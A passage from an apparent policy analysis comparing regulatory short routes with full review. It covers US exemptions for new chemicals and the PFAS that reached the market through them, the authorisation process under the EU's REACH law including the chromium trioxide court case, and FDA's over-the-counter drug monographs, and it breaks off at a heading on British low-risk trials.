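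By 1995 EPA had reviewed more than 2,000 polymers under the 21-day procedure and more than 10,000 through full notices. It found that an "overwhelming number" of companies using the 21-day procedure had classified their polymers correctly, but gave no percentage. EPA decided that checking these polymers was a poor use of its staff and abolished the advance notice. It first proposed replacing it with a notice within 30 days after production began, but then chose the annual count instead. It also widened eligibility for the exemption. According to EPA's *Polymer Exemption for New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 34% of the premanufacture notices filed before the change would have qualified for the new exemption.

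In return, manufacturers took on more of the burden of proof. Under the old procedure they could decide that a polymer qualified on any reasonable basis, including experience with similar polymers. They now generally have to measure the molecular weight and the share of small fragments before they start production, and keep the results at the factory for inspectors. They do not have to repeat the measurements when they change the process, although EPA expects them to check that the polymer still qualifies.

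EPA's evidence supported part of this change. It showed that companies could apply the conditions when they knew someone would read their notices, but not how careful they would be if nobody read them. The conditions also take expertise to apply. Keller and Heckman, a law firm that advises chemical companies, points out that EPA may treat polymers with very different properties as the same substance, and nearly identical ones as different substances.

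The 2,000 notices also provided little evidence about the polymers that EPA was exempting for the first time. The 1984 rule had excluded polymers made from ingredients containing halogens, the group of elements that includes fluorine and chlorine. EPA relied instead on the polymers of this kind that it had seen through full notices. It removed the exclusion when it stopped reviewing individual polymers.

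### Small quantities and low exposure

Under the other two exemptions, EPA still receives a notice for each chemical. The low-volume exemption, created in 1985, originally covered chemicals made in quantities of up to 1,000 kilograms a year. In 1995 EPA raised the limit to 10,000 kilograms, close to the 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kilograms) that the chemical manufacturers had requested in 1981.

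The company sends EPA a notice 30 days before production. EPA assesses the risk as if the company would make the full 10,000 kilograms, unless the company commits to making less. EPA rejects the application if it suspects serious harm to health or significant harm to the environment, or if it cannot conclude that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk. It can also approve a chemical on condition that the company adds safety measures.

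EPA created the low-release exemption in the same 1995 rule, which the Federal Register (1995) sets out in detail. It has no limit on quantity. Instead, the company has to show that almost none of the chemical will reach people or the environment:

- Consumers and the general public must have no exposure beyond the small amounts allowed in water and air, and the company must adequately control any exposure of its workers.
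- Releases to rivers and lakes must not raise the concentration above one part per billion. Someone who drank two litres of such water every day would take in about 0.7 milligrams a year, which is below EPA's limit of 1 milligram.
- The average concentration in air from incineration must not exceed one microgram per cubic metre.
- The company may not put the chemical in landfill unless it shows that the amount reaching groundwater would be negligible, for instance because the chemical breaks down within days or clings to soil.

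Unlike the polymer exemption, the low-release exemption depends on exposure rather than hazard, so EPA holds the company to the uses and controls in its notice and, with some exceptions, to the same factory. The low-volume exemption has the same restrictions. EPA warned applicants that 30 days would not usually be enough time to study toxicity data closely, and advised those with a lot of data to file a full notice.

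These exemptions save less work than the one for polymers. EPA estimated in 2010 that a low-volume or low-release notice took as much effort to prepare as a premanufacture notice. The exemptions do save time and fees. In 2024 EPA set the fee at $37,000 for a premanufacture notice and $10,870 for either exemption, while a company that certifies its own polymer pays nothing.

### How PFAS got through

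PFAS are useful because the bond between carbon and fluorine is extremely strong. Manufacturers attach fluorinated chains to polymers so that carpets, textiles and paper resist oil, water and stains. In 1984 EPA kept such polymers out of the exemption. Its main concern was the small molecules, such as vinyl chloride, left over in halogen polymers, and it included monomers with fluorinated chains among those with documented problems. Some manufacturers argued that fluorine did not belong on the list because its bond with carbon was so stable.

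EPA came to agree. It proposed removing the halogen exclusion in 1993, received no comments, and removed it in 1995. EPA's *Premanufacture Notification Exemption for Polymers* (2010), which reversed the decision, explains that the best information in 1995 suggested that most of these polymers were chemically stable and would not present an unreasonable risk.

In 1999, 3M gave EPA preliminary reports that one PFAS, known as PFOS, was widespread in people, wildlife and the environment. In May 2000, 3M announced it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. A national survey later found PFOS and three other PFAS in more than 98% of blood samples from Americans aged 12 and over. In animal studies, PFOS and a similar chemical, PFOA, damaged the liver and harmed reproduction and development.

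EPA thought that exempt polymers might account for some of the PFAS in the environment, but it was uncertain how much. The fluorinated chains hardly break down, but the rest of the polymer can, which releases the chains. Incineration at too low a temperature may also release them.

The size limits missed the problem because companies measure small fragments when they make a polymer, and these fragments appear years later. The exclusion for polymers that break down also missed it, because it covers only breakdown that the manufacturer intends or could reasonably expect. In 1995 EPA did not expect this breakdown and, as far as it knew, neither did the industry.

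Nobody knows exactly how many fluorinated polymers were exempted, because the annual reports gave only totals. EPA estimated a maximum of 252 over the 14 years from 1996 to 2009. Companies had reported an average of 292 exempt polymers a year between 1996 and 2006, and EPA assumed that at most 6% of them, or about 18 a year, contained the fluorinated groups.

By these figures, the safe harbour also saved little. EPA estimated that a company with a new fluorinated polymer would pay about $22,400 more for a full notice, including the cost of delay. For 252 polymers, this comes to about $5.6 million. The estimate leaves out EPA's staff time and the cost of any tests or restrictions it might have imposed, but even several times that sum is small for chemicals that stay in the environment indefinitely.

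Full review might not have stopped the first of these polymers, because EPA's reviewers in 1996 had the same information as the people who wrote the exemption and had already cleared halogen polymers through ordinary review. After 1999 they would have known more about the risks. A reviewer who received a notice in 2001 could have asked for tests, but under the exemption up to 18 fluorinated polymers a year could go into production without EPA review. EPA proposed to exclude them from the exemption only in 2006 and finished the rule in January 2010.

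### Closing the routes

The 2010 rule excluded polymers with even the shortest fluorinated chains, except where these were present only as impurities. Longer chains seemed more dangerous, but EPA did not have enough data to say which lengths were safe. Manufacturers complained that EPA was treating a varied group of polymers as if they were all alike, and that it should examine each one on its merits. EPA replied that a full notice would allow it to do that.

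Companies already making such polymers under the exemption could continue until 27 January 2012, and after that only if EPA had cleared the polymer by another route. EPA first proposed a one-year transition, but allowed two years after manufacturers asked for more time. The rule did not affect polymers already on the Inventory.

EPA explicitly offered manufacturers another route, the low-volume exemption, which had by then become a common way for PFAS to reach the market. EPA granted several hundred of these exemptions for PFAS before 2021, with about 600 a commonly cited figure. An annual limit is a poor safeguard against a chemical that does not break down. A company that made 10,000 kilograms a year for 20 years would have made 200 tonnes, and most of whatever escaped would still be in the environment.

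In April 2021 EPA announced that PFAS were unlikely to qualify for the low-volume exemption. Over the next few years it received eight applications and granted none. Several applications lacked information, and when EPA did not know whether a chemical built up in living things, it treated that as a possible danger. EPA could not order tests under the exemption, and the 30-day review was too short to resolve the doubts.

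The 2024 rule, in force since 17 January 2025, made the policy permanent. It bars PFAS from both the low-volume and the low-release exemptions, and EPA rejects any such application on receipt without assessing the chemical. The exclusion also covers chemicals that could reasonably be expected to break down into PFAS, which was the problem with the fluorinated polymers. A second exclusion covers certain chemicals that persist in the environment, build up in living things and are toxic.

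EPA also now requires companies seeking these exemptions to wait for its decision before starting production. Previously, they could start after 30 days even if EPA had not responded. EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost industry about $203,000 more a year and save the agency about $1.1 million, mainly because better notices would reduce repeated work.

The rule did not cancel the older exemptions, whereas in 2010 EPA had given existing producers a deadline. EPA had asked companies in 2021 to give up their PFAS exemptions voluntarily, and environmental groups had wanted it to revoke them. UL Solutions' *EPA Amends New Chemicals Regulations Under TSCA*, a summary for manufacturers, notes that EPA was not revoking them "at this time". A company that obtained an exemption in 2015 can therefore keep making a PFAS under the exemption's conditions, while a competitor with a safer PFAS needs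 a full review.

### Objections and changes since 2024

The American Chemistry Council, successor to the association that had petitioned in 1981, said that EPA had missed a chance to make reviews faster and more predictable. Indian Chemical News' *ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule* (2024) reports that the council also complained that EPA was nowhere near meeting the 90-day deadline and that losing the low-volume route was an unnecessary hurdle for PFAS. Other industry critics argued that PFAS were too varied for a single exclusion and that EPA had no evidence of risk for the whole group. The US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy had also complained that EPA had not adequately assessed the effect on small firms, according to the office's *EPA Finalizes Changes to the New Chemicals Regulations Under the TSCA* (2024).

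EPA answered that excluding PFAS from a short route was not a finding that all of them were dangerous. This answer is sound, since a company with a harmless PFAS can still get it approved through a full review. But a needless review also causes delay, so the exclusion is harder to defend if reviews take far longer than the law allows. EPA had partly accepted this point for computer chips, where some PFAS are hard to replace. It said it was reviewing new chemicals for that industry in about a third of the time it took for others.

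Environmentalists also objected to the 2024 rule, and Environmental Defense Fund asked a federal appeals court to review it in January 2025 (Environmental Defense Fund, *Petition for Review*, 2025). Environmental groups have sued over individual approvals too. In August 2026 Earthjustice, an environmental law group, announced that two organisations had sued over EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026). Opponents cannot challenge a self-certified polymer in this way because EPA issues no approval for it.

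The delays continued into mid-2026. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that EPA had slightly reduced its backlog of new chemical notices but was falling further behind on its deadlines under the Act as a whole. EPA's power to charge the fees that help pay for the reviews was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

Republican committee leaders in both houses had used the expiry to propose wider changes. Mondaq's legal newsletter *The Chemical Compound* (2026) describes a House draft from January and a Senate draft from February. Both would speed up the review of some chemicals. The Senate draft would also write the low-volume and low-release exemptions into the Act, with changes. Depending on the wording, that could make it harder for EPA to narrow them by rule, as it did in 2024. Democrats objected to both drafts at the hearings, and *The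 Chemical Compound* suggests that Congress might simply extend the fees.

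## European chemicals law: cost-benefit analysis for the worst substances only

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), lets a company sell most chemicals once it has registered them. The company has to analyse benefits, risks and alternatives only if the authorities have put its substance on a list of the most hazardous ones. American law, by contrast, requires a review of every new chemical unless it qualifies for an exemption. REACH was enacted as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), which also created the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to handle the files.

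In this two-track regime, registration is the short route and an application for authorisation is the full review. A company can use the short route without showing that its substance is harmless, and the authorities must show that the substance is hazardous before they can remove it from that route.

### Data by the tonne

Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it, whether the substance is new or decades old. The company sends ECHA a dossier on the substance's properties and safe use, and must supply more data at higher tonnages.

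| Tonnes a year, per company | Main health and environmental data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, toxicity to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | 28-day animal study, screening for reproductive harm, toxicity to fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90-day animal study, harm to unborn animals, long-term toxicity to aquatic life |
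| 1,000 or more | Fuller study of reproduction, further long-term environmental tests |

ECHA checks within three weeks that a new dossier is complete, but this check does not cover the quality of the data. The company can start production if it hears no objection in that time. ECHA later examines some of the dossiers more closely.

The tonnage threshold applies to each company separately, so if twenty importers each bring in 900 kilograms of a substance a year, 18 tonnes enter the EU and nobody has to register it.

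The law also requires tests for the worst hazards only at higher tonnages, if at all. A company that makes five tonnes of a substance a year does not need an animal study of reproductive harm, and a two-year cancer study is not routine at any tonnage. Authorities can hardly list a substance for a hazard that nobody has tested for, so the short route is least reliable for substances made in small amounts.

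Companies do not have to register polymers, whatever the quantity, but they generally have to register the monomers. Unlike the American exemption for polymers, the European one does not depend on their size, charge or reactivity. The legislators meant it to last until there was a practical and affordable way to identify the polymers that pose a risk.

### How a substance loses the short route

Article 57 of REACH sets out the properties that can lead to full review:

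- The substance is known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. Suspicion is not enough.
- It is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that it breaks down slowly, builds up in living things and poisons them.
- It is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, even if nobody has shown that it is toxic.
- Scientific evidence shows probable serious effects that cause an equivalent level of concern. Chemicals that disrupt hormones are the usual example.

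Equivalent concern calls for a judgement in each case, while the other properties have published criteria.

A national government, or ECHA at the request of the European Commission (the EU's executive), starts the process with a dossier arguing that a substance has one of these properties. ECHA invites comments. If it receives any, a committee of the member states must agree unanimously. If the committee cannot agree, the Commission decides. ECHA then adds the substance to the candidate list. Listing does not restrict the substance's use, but suppliers must tell business customers about any article that contains more than 0.1% of it, and must tell consumers who ask.

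ECHA next recommends which candidates should move to Annex XIV, the list of substances that need authorisation. It gives priority to substances that are persistent, have widely dispersed uses or are sold in large volumes. The Commission makes the final choice after a vote by the member states. Each entry has a "sunset date", after which nobody may use the substance without an authorisation, and an application deadline at least 18 months earlier. A company that applies by the deadline may keep using the substance until the Commission decides.

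Tonnage no longer matters at the authorisation stage, so a workshop that uses a few kilograms a year needs an authorisation just as a large factory does. However, the Commission can exempt a use if other EU legislation already controls the risk properly, which creates a small safe harbour within the full review.

### What an applicant has to show

Article 60 offers two grounds for authorisation. Under the first, the Commission must grant authorisation if the applicant shows adequate control, which broadly means keeping exposure below the level at which harm is expected. This ground does not cover the many carcinogens that have no known safe level, or persistent and bioaccumulative substances.

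For those, the applicant must meet a harder test, reproduced in REACH Online's *Title VII*. The socio-economic benefits must outweigh the risk to health or the environment, and there must be no suitable alternative substance or technology. The Commission takes account of opinions from ECHA's committees on risk and on socio-economic analysis.

An application for authorisation identifies the substance and the uses it covers, and includes a chemical safety report and an analysis of alternatives, covering their risks and their technical and economic feasibility. If a suitable alternative exists, the applicant must add a plan and timetable for switching to it. The socio-economic analysis is optional under REACH, but an applicant who cannot show adequate control of the risks is unlikely to get authorisation without one.

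Suppose a plating workshop asks to use a carcinogen for seven more years. Fifty workers are exposed to it, and forty years at that level would give each an extra 4-in-1,000 chance of lung cancer. The expected number of cases is 0.2 over forty years, or 0.035 over seven. If the analyst values a case at €4 million, the risk comes to €140,000. If a refusal would close the plating line at a cost of €3 million, the benefits of continued use are about 21 times the risk, and would still be about double if exposure were ten times as high.

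Now suppose the workshop could switch to another coating for €500,000. A refusal would then cost only that much, so the benefit of the authorisation is €500,000. This exceeds €140,000 but is well below the €1.4 million for the higher exposure. Article 60 would also rule out the authorisation if the other coating counted as a suitable alternative. When few people are exposed, the dispute is therefore mostly about alternatives, which the applicant knows far more about than the committees do.

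The committees have ten months to produce draft opinions. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision, which the member states vote on. Every authorisation has a review period, and a holder who wants to keep it must submit a review report at least 18 months before the period ends.

### Chromium trioxide

Chromium trioxide contains hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal that causes lung cancer when people inhale it. Platers use it to coat machine parts with hard chrome, and the aerospace industry uses it to protect metal from corrosion. The EU added it to Annex XIV in 2013, with a sunset date in September 2017.

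An authorisation covers the holder's customers as well as the holder, so suppliers can apply on behalf of everyone they sell to. Chemservice and several other companies filed such a joint application for the mixing of plating chemicals, functional chrome plating, aerospace coatings and surface treatments for cars, buildings and general engineering, among other uses. Small workshops did not have to write their own applications, but the analysis had to describe very different products and sites.

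The Commission granted the authorisation at the end of 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*. This was more than three years after the sunset date, and users had continued to use the substance under the transitional rule.

Sweden had already challenged a similar decision, the authorisation of lead chromates, which Hunter (2021), in *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*, describes as an ingredient of old-fashioned road-marking paint. In February 2021 the EU's Court of Justice found that the Commission had failed to verify that there were no alternatives (VATupdate, *ECJ Research and Technological Development C-389/19 P Commission vs Sweden*, 2021). In the same week, a committee of the European Parliament said it would sue over chromium trioxide.

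On 20 April 2023, in Case C-144/21, the Court ruled for Parliament and annulled the authorisation for most of the uses in dispute. The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a case note, explains that the Commission had weighed the benefits using an inadequate risk assessment and deficient information about alternatives. The Court kept the authorisation in effect for a year because otherwise no rules would have governed the chemical's use.

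The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) sets out what applicants now have to do:

- They must describe each use precisely enough for a meaningful analysis of alternatives, leaving only negligible uncertainty about whether one exists. They may group similar products, but an inspector must be able to tell which group a product belongs to. Phrases such as "various items" are too broad.
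- They must justify each function that they need the substance for, and the level of performance. A company that says its customers would reject a substitute needs strong evidence, including evidence that it tried to persuade them.
- Their exposure data must represent every site. If a site has no measurements, the applicant must show that its conditions and safety measures are similar enough to those at the measured sites.

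These demands fit the purpose of full review, but the judgment's immediate effect was perverse. The Commission had made no new decision when the year ran out in April 2024, so the original application still counted as pending. The workshops it covered could go on using chromium trioxide without being bound by the safety conditions and monitoring duties in the annulled authorisation. The Commission noted that the holder in an earlier case had voluntarily kept to at least some of its conditions. Other workshops needed their own authorisation before they could start. American producers with old exemptions for PFAS have a similar advantage over newcomers.

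The judgment also added to the queue of applications. The Commission found that 12 other pending applications had incomplete analyses of alternatives and asked for more information. Two consortia that included most of the affected users had already submitted review reports, which the Commission had to treat as new applications. One filed its report in February 2023 and resubmitted it as an application in February 2024, and ECHA's committees had still not finished their opinion on it in May 2025. The Commission acknowledged "considerable delays" and said the number of applications was well beyond its capacity.

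A joint application spreads the cost over many users but tends to be too vague to satisfy the Court. Separate applications are more precise, but they overload the officials who read them. Companies that treat tin-plated steel with chromium trioxide had already let their part of the joint authorisation expire, and individual firms had obtained their own.

### From applications to common limits

Later in 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction to replace authorisation for hexavalent chromium. A restriction is a general rule that bans a substance or sets conditions for its use. The authorities, rather than each user, have to justify it, which includes analysing its costs and benefits.

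According to ChemLinked, a consultancy's news service, ECHA proposed limit values for each category of use and gave companies 18 months to meet them. This would in effect replace full review with a safe harbour, because a plater who kept within the limits could continue without proving that no alternative existed. Kaplow's argument favours a rule here, since officials have been answering much the same question about chrome plating for years. Průmyslová ekologie's *Březnová jednání RAC a SEAC* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the two committees adopted five opinions on applications for authorisation and agreed 11 drafts, all of them on hexavalent chromium.

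The change weakens the pressure to replace the substance, because an application forces a company to look for a substitute, while a limit value only requires it to control exposure. The effect therefore depends heavily on how strict the limits are. ECHA proposed options of varying strictness, and Sagentia's *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium (VI) substances* predicts that users of large volumes could struggle to meet the emission limits under any of them.

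The restriction would also go beyond Annex XIV. Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Advances REACH Restriction Proposal for Certain Chromium(VI) Substances* notes that it includes barium chromate, in case companies switch to it.

On 19 November 2026 the committee for socio-economic analysis adopted a final opinion supporting the restriction, tv3.lt's *„Amžinųjų chemikalų“ yra ir keptuvėse* reports. The Commission should now draft the legal text within three months and put it to a vote of the member states. In February the trade site Průmyslová ekologie expected the restriction by the end of 2028, 15 years after chromium trioxide was added to Annex XIV. The Commission had just extended 88 existing authorisations for hexavalent chromium, so their holders would not have to prepare review reports that the restriction would soon make pointless.

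### What the lists miss

Under this design, a hazardous substance is wrongly exempt until the authorities list it, and the cost grows with every year of delay. If a substance does €20 million of harm a year and the authorities take ten years to act, the delay costs €200 million. Ten years is realistic. Carlos de Prada, who runs a Spanish campaign against toxic chemicals in the home, says more than a decade can pass between first identifying a hazardous substance and restricting it (El Español, *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos*, 2026).

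The European Court of Auditors found similar problems with PFAS. Its *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) counts about 10,000 of these chemicals, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. Most are still not registered, because companies make or import less than a tonne a year or because the chemicals are polymers (Boursorama, *PFAS : le bouclier réglementaire de l'UE présente "de nombreuses failles"*, 2026). Restricting a single PFAS takes five years on average.

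Enforcement is weak too. dpa-AFX's *Rechnungshof* (2026) reports the auditors' criticism that companies largely check their own compliance. A third of member states told the auditors they made no targeted checks on PFAS under the chemicals laws.

It is hard to judge from the authorisation files whether listing alone persuades companies to switch, because companies that drop a substance when it reaches the candidate list never apply. The chromium cases show that many companies will pay for an application when the substitutes perform worse. Switching does not always reduce the hazard. The auditors cite research showing that companies have replaced restricted PFAS with unrestricted ones of similar structure, a practice regulators call regrettable substitution.

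### The abandoned revision

In 2020, the Commission promised to revise REACH. The reform would have regulated whole groups of substances together and dealt better with hormone disruptors and with exposure to several chemicals at once, according to HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra la reforma de los químicos peligrosos*. After several postponements, the Commission produced a draft in September 2025, but its internal scrutiny board rejected it.

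On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal to reopen REACH, saying that companies needed legal certainty and that the timing was wrong. The law therefore remains in force with its two tracks unchanged.

Chemical manufacturers had lobbied for this outcome, but some of their opponents also feared a revision. Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*, which relays reporting by Politico, says left-wing members worried that the right, stronger since the 2024 elections, would use a revision to weaken the law. A lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth shared this concern.

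The Commission plans to amend the annexes of REACH instead of fully revising it, through a committee of member states and without a vote in Parliament. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that this appears to rule out registration of polymers and changes to the authorisation procedure. The Commission could still require more data on substances made in small quantities, which would help it find hazards that current tests miss.

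## Medicines: over-the-counter drugs in the United States and low-risk trials in Britain

In the United States, a company can sell a non-prescription medicine without full review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if every active ingredient is on the FDA's list and the product meets the conditions that come with the list. European chemicals law instead uses a list to single out the worst substances for full review.

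### A recipe anyone can follow

A company with a new medicine must normally file a new drug application. FDA's staff examine the laboratory and animal studies, the clinical trials, the manufacturing process and the label, and weigh the benefits against the risks. Since 2024 FDA has charged more than $4 million to review an application that contains clinical data.

Many painkillers, antacids, cough medicines and sunscreens are sold without an approved new drug application. They instead follow an over-the-counter monograph, which FDA describes as a "rule book" for one category of treatment. The monograph sets out the permitted active ingredients, doses, uses and label wording, and any tests the maker must run. Under US law, a product that follows it is considered "generally recognized as safe and effective".

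| | New drug application | Monograph |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the evidence | The finished product | The active ingredient, at stated doses and for stated uses |
| Source of the evidence | The applicant, for its own product | Earlier studies, which every later maker relies on |
| Tests of the finished product | Clinical trials, or proof that it matches an approved drug | Quality checks and any test in the monograph |
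| Step before sale | FDA's approval | Registering the factory and listing the product |

Suppose a company mixes three sunscreen ingredients. Under FDA's *Final Administrative Order (OTC000039)* (2026), the latest change to the sunscreen monograph, each ingredient must stay within its own maximum concentration and contribute a sun protection factor (SPF) of at least 2. The finished cream needs an SPF of at least twice the number of ingredients, here 6. The company measures the SPF by a set method, prints the required label and starts selling. Like the American maker of an exempt polymer, it decides for itself that the product qualifies.

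### Ingredients instead of products

In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. FDA then had to deal with the non-prescription medicines already on sale, which it estimated numbered at least 100,000. A review of several hundred had found good evidence of effectiveness for only about a quarter. Examining 100,000 products at a rate of ten every working day would have taken FDA 40 years.

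These products shared only a few hundred active ingredients, so in 1972 FDA decided to review the ingredients. *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform* (2021) treats that decision as the start of the modern system. Panels of outside experts took one type of treatment at a time and sorted each ingredient into one of three categories:

- Category I: generally recognised as safe and effective for the use.
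- Category II: not generally recognised as safe and effective, or sold with unacceptable claims.
- Category III: too little evidence to decide.

FDA published each panel's report, then a tentative monograph, then a final one, and took comments at each stage. In the meantime it generally left products in Categories I and III on the market. Makers of Category III ingredients had little reason to hurry, since they could keep selling without the missing evidence while the monograph was unfinished. In 1979 a federal court ruled in *Cutler v. Kennedy* that FDA could not let them continue once the monograph was final, which made a final monograph even less attractive to them.

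Some monographs stayed unfinished for decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs*. In the 1970s, FDA first proposed a monograph for antibacterial soaps, which often contained the germ-killer triclosan. It finished the part on consumer soaps in 2016, after an environmental group sued. FDA also had to go through the same stages to correct a monograph. It acknowledged in its *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drug Monograph Process* that it could not make changes quickly "even when addressing significant safety concerns".

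### Phenylpropanolamine

Phenylpropanolamine shrinks the blood vessels in the nose and dulls the appetite, so companies put it in cold remedies and slimming pills. Expert panels placed it in Category I for colds in 1976 and for weight loss in 1982. FDA postponed a final decision because it was worried about the drug's effect on blood pressure, and companies kept selling it.

From 1979, doctors published reports of patients, many of them young women, who had bled into the brain after taking phenylpropanolamine, often for the first time. Such reports prove little on their own, because some young women have strokes anyway and millions of people took the drug. The manufacturers eventually agreed to pay for a systematic study, which researchers at Yale ran from 1994 to 1999. Kernan and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2000.

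Researchers compared 702 patients aged 18 to 49 who had suffered a haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in or around the brain) with 1,376 similar people who had not. Six of the patients and one person in the comparison group had recently taken phenylpropanolamine to lose weight. If both groups had used it equally often, about 12 people in the comparison group would have taken it. All seven users were women. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the weight-loss pills multiplied a woman's odds of a stroke by 16.6. The estimate was very imprecise because there were so few users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 182.

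The evidence on cold remedies was weaker. Women taking phenylpropanolamine for the first time, always in a cold remedy, had about three times the odds of haemorrhagic stroke, but the confidence interval included no effect. The study found no increase among men.

FDA estimated that the drug caused 200 to 500 strokes a year among people aged 18 to 49. At that rate, it would have caused 4,200 to 10,500 strokes in the 21 years between the first reports and the study, although sales varied and the estimate is based on a handful of cases. In November 2000 FDA asked companies to stop selling the drug, and they did so without waiting for a rule. FDA did not propose moving it to Category II until December 2005.

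Full review before sale would probably have missed the danger too. If a drug causes a stroke in one user in 100,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 3% chance of including even one case. Requiring an approved application would have made more difference after sale, because companies with one had to report serious side effects to FDA, while companies selling under a monograph had no such duty until the end of 2007.

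### Administrative orders

Congress overhauled the system in March 2020 through the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law. FDA can now change a monograph by administrative order, which means publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final order, without the three rounds of rulemaking. Ropes & Gray's *CARES Act Includes Overhaul of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drug Monograph Framework* (2020) describes a faster procedure for imminent hazards to public health, and an 18-month period of exclusive sales for companies that obtain certain changes.

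The Act also created user fees. Companies pay a yearly fee for each factory that makes monograph drugs and a fee, initially $500,000, for each request that FDA add an ingredient. Congress had funded most of the earlier work from FDA's general budget, and FDA had little money for it.

The Act turned the existing texts of FDA's old, unfinished decisions into final orders on the day it passed. Category I ingredients could still be sold under these orders, but Category II ingredients could not after 180 days unless FDA extended the period. Many Category III ingredients could also stay on sale, so the Act ended the paperwork for them without settling whether they worked.

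### The decongestant that does not work

After phenylpropanolamine disappeared, the main decongestant in American cold tablets was pseudoephedrine. Criminals can turn it into methamphetamine, so in 2006 Congress made pharmacies keep it behind the counter. To keep their products on open shelves, many companies switched to phenylephrine, which FDA had included in its final decongestant monograph in 1994, based on the 1976 panel's advice.

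Phenylephrine works as a nasal spray. When someone swallows it, the gut and liver break it down, and less than 1% of the dose reaches the blood in active form. Much of the favourable evidence from the 1970s came from a single laboratory, and other laboratories failed to reproduce the results. Hatton and Hendeles, two pharmacy researchers at the University of Florida, petitioned FDA about the dose in 2007 and asked it to remove the ingredient in 2015. That year Meltzer and colleagues reported a trial in which 539 adults with hay fever took a placebo or up to 40 milligrams every four hours, four times the monograph dose. No dose did better than the placebo.

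In September 2023 FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the evidence did not support the monograph dose of oral phenylephrine. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph* reports that the advisers also agreed that the data did not show a higher dose to be safe and effective. In November 2024 FDA proposed to remove the ingredient from the monograph and took comments until May 2025.

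The faster procedure did not apply to oral phenylephrine because the drug was not endangering anyone. RAPS's *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from use* quotes Peter Stein, then head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, as telling reporters that "there is no safety concern". The trade publication HBW Insight expected the proposal to be the first under the new process to meet industry opposition, and so to test whether the process was really faster.

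The process has been slow so far. In July 2026 FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* still advised consumers that companies could keep selling the products. The proposed removal would take effect a year after a final order, so even an order issued that month would have left the products on the shelves until July 2027, almost four years after the vote.

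Americans spent about $1.76 billion on products containing oral phenylephrine in 2022. At that rate, they would have spent about $5 billion between the vote and July 2026. Much less than that was wasted, because many of the products also contain a painkiller or cough suppressant that works. Still, the exemption was a mistake that full review should have caught, because a new drug application must include trials showing that the product works, and a tablet that performs no better than a placebo would fail them.

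### Adding one sunscreen ingredient

Adding an ingredient to a monograph can be as hard as removing one. Before 2026, American sunscreen makers could choose from 16 active ingredients, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Here Comes the Sun(screen)* (2026), and FDA had added none since the late 1990s. Europeans had more choice, partly because European law treats sunscreens as cosmetics. In the United States they are drugs because their makers claim they prevent sunburn.

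Bemotrizinol, which absorbs both main types of ultraviolet light, has been in European sunscreens since about 2000. Its maker asked FDA to consider it in 2005, under a procedure for ingredients with a long record of use abroad. In the Sunscreen Innovation Act of 2014, Congress set deadlines for FDA to review bemotrizinol and seven other waiting ingredients. FDA said it needed more data on all eight.

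DSM Nutritional Products filed a request for bemotrizinol under the new process on 23 September 2024. FDA proposed to accept the ingredient in December 2025 and issued the final order on 10 June 2026, 625 days after the request. Bemotrizinol was the first ingredient that FDA added to any monograph through the new process (Venable, *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) called the proposal long overdue and reported that FDA had acknowledged its past delays.

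The evidence resembled that for a new drug. It included two independent trials of effectiveness in people, animal studies, and tests showing that the skin absorbs very little bemotrizinol. FDA accepted concentrations of up to 6% in creams, sticks, and sprays in which no propellant touches the sunscreen. DSM also wanted to use bemotrizinol in ordinary aerosol cans and submitted ten weeks of stability data. FDA refused because ten weeks was too short, details of the method were missing, and DSM had not reported the starting level of the ingredient.

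The 16 older ingredients may be used in ordinary aerosols and even powders because Congress allowed those forms for them by law in 2020. Most of them might not get onto the list today. In 2021 FDA proposed to find only two of them, zinc oxide and titanium dioxide, safe and effective. It had safety concerns about two others, aminobenzoic acid and trolamine salicylate, and wanted more data on the remaining 12. FDA's own trials had found that several of these passed through the skin into the blood in amounts large enough to call for further safety tests. The proposal was still pending in June 2026, so manufacturers could still use all 16. FDA had required better evidence for the new ingredient than it had for most of the ingredients already in use.

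Delay harms the public as well as the company, since some people would use more sunscreen if they liked it better, though nobody knows how many cancers this would prevent. The company also has reason to hesitate before paying for studies, because every competitor can use an ingredient once it is in a monograph. The exclusive period is meant to solve this. Only DSM and its licensees may sell sunscreens with bemotrizinol for 18 months from 9 August 2026, when the order took effect, until about February 2028. Eighteen months may be too short to recover the cost of large trials for an ingredient with a smaller market.

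### Low-risk trials in Britain

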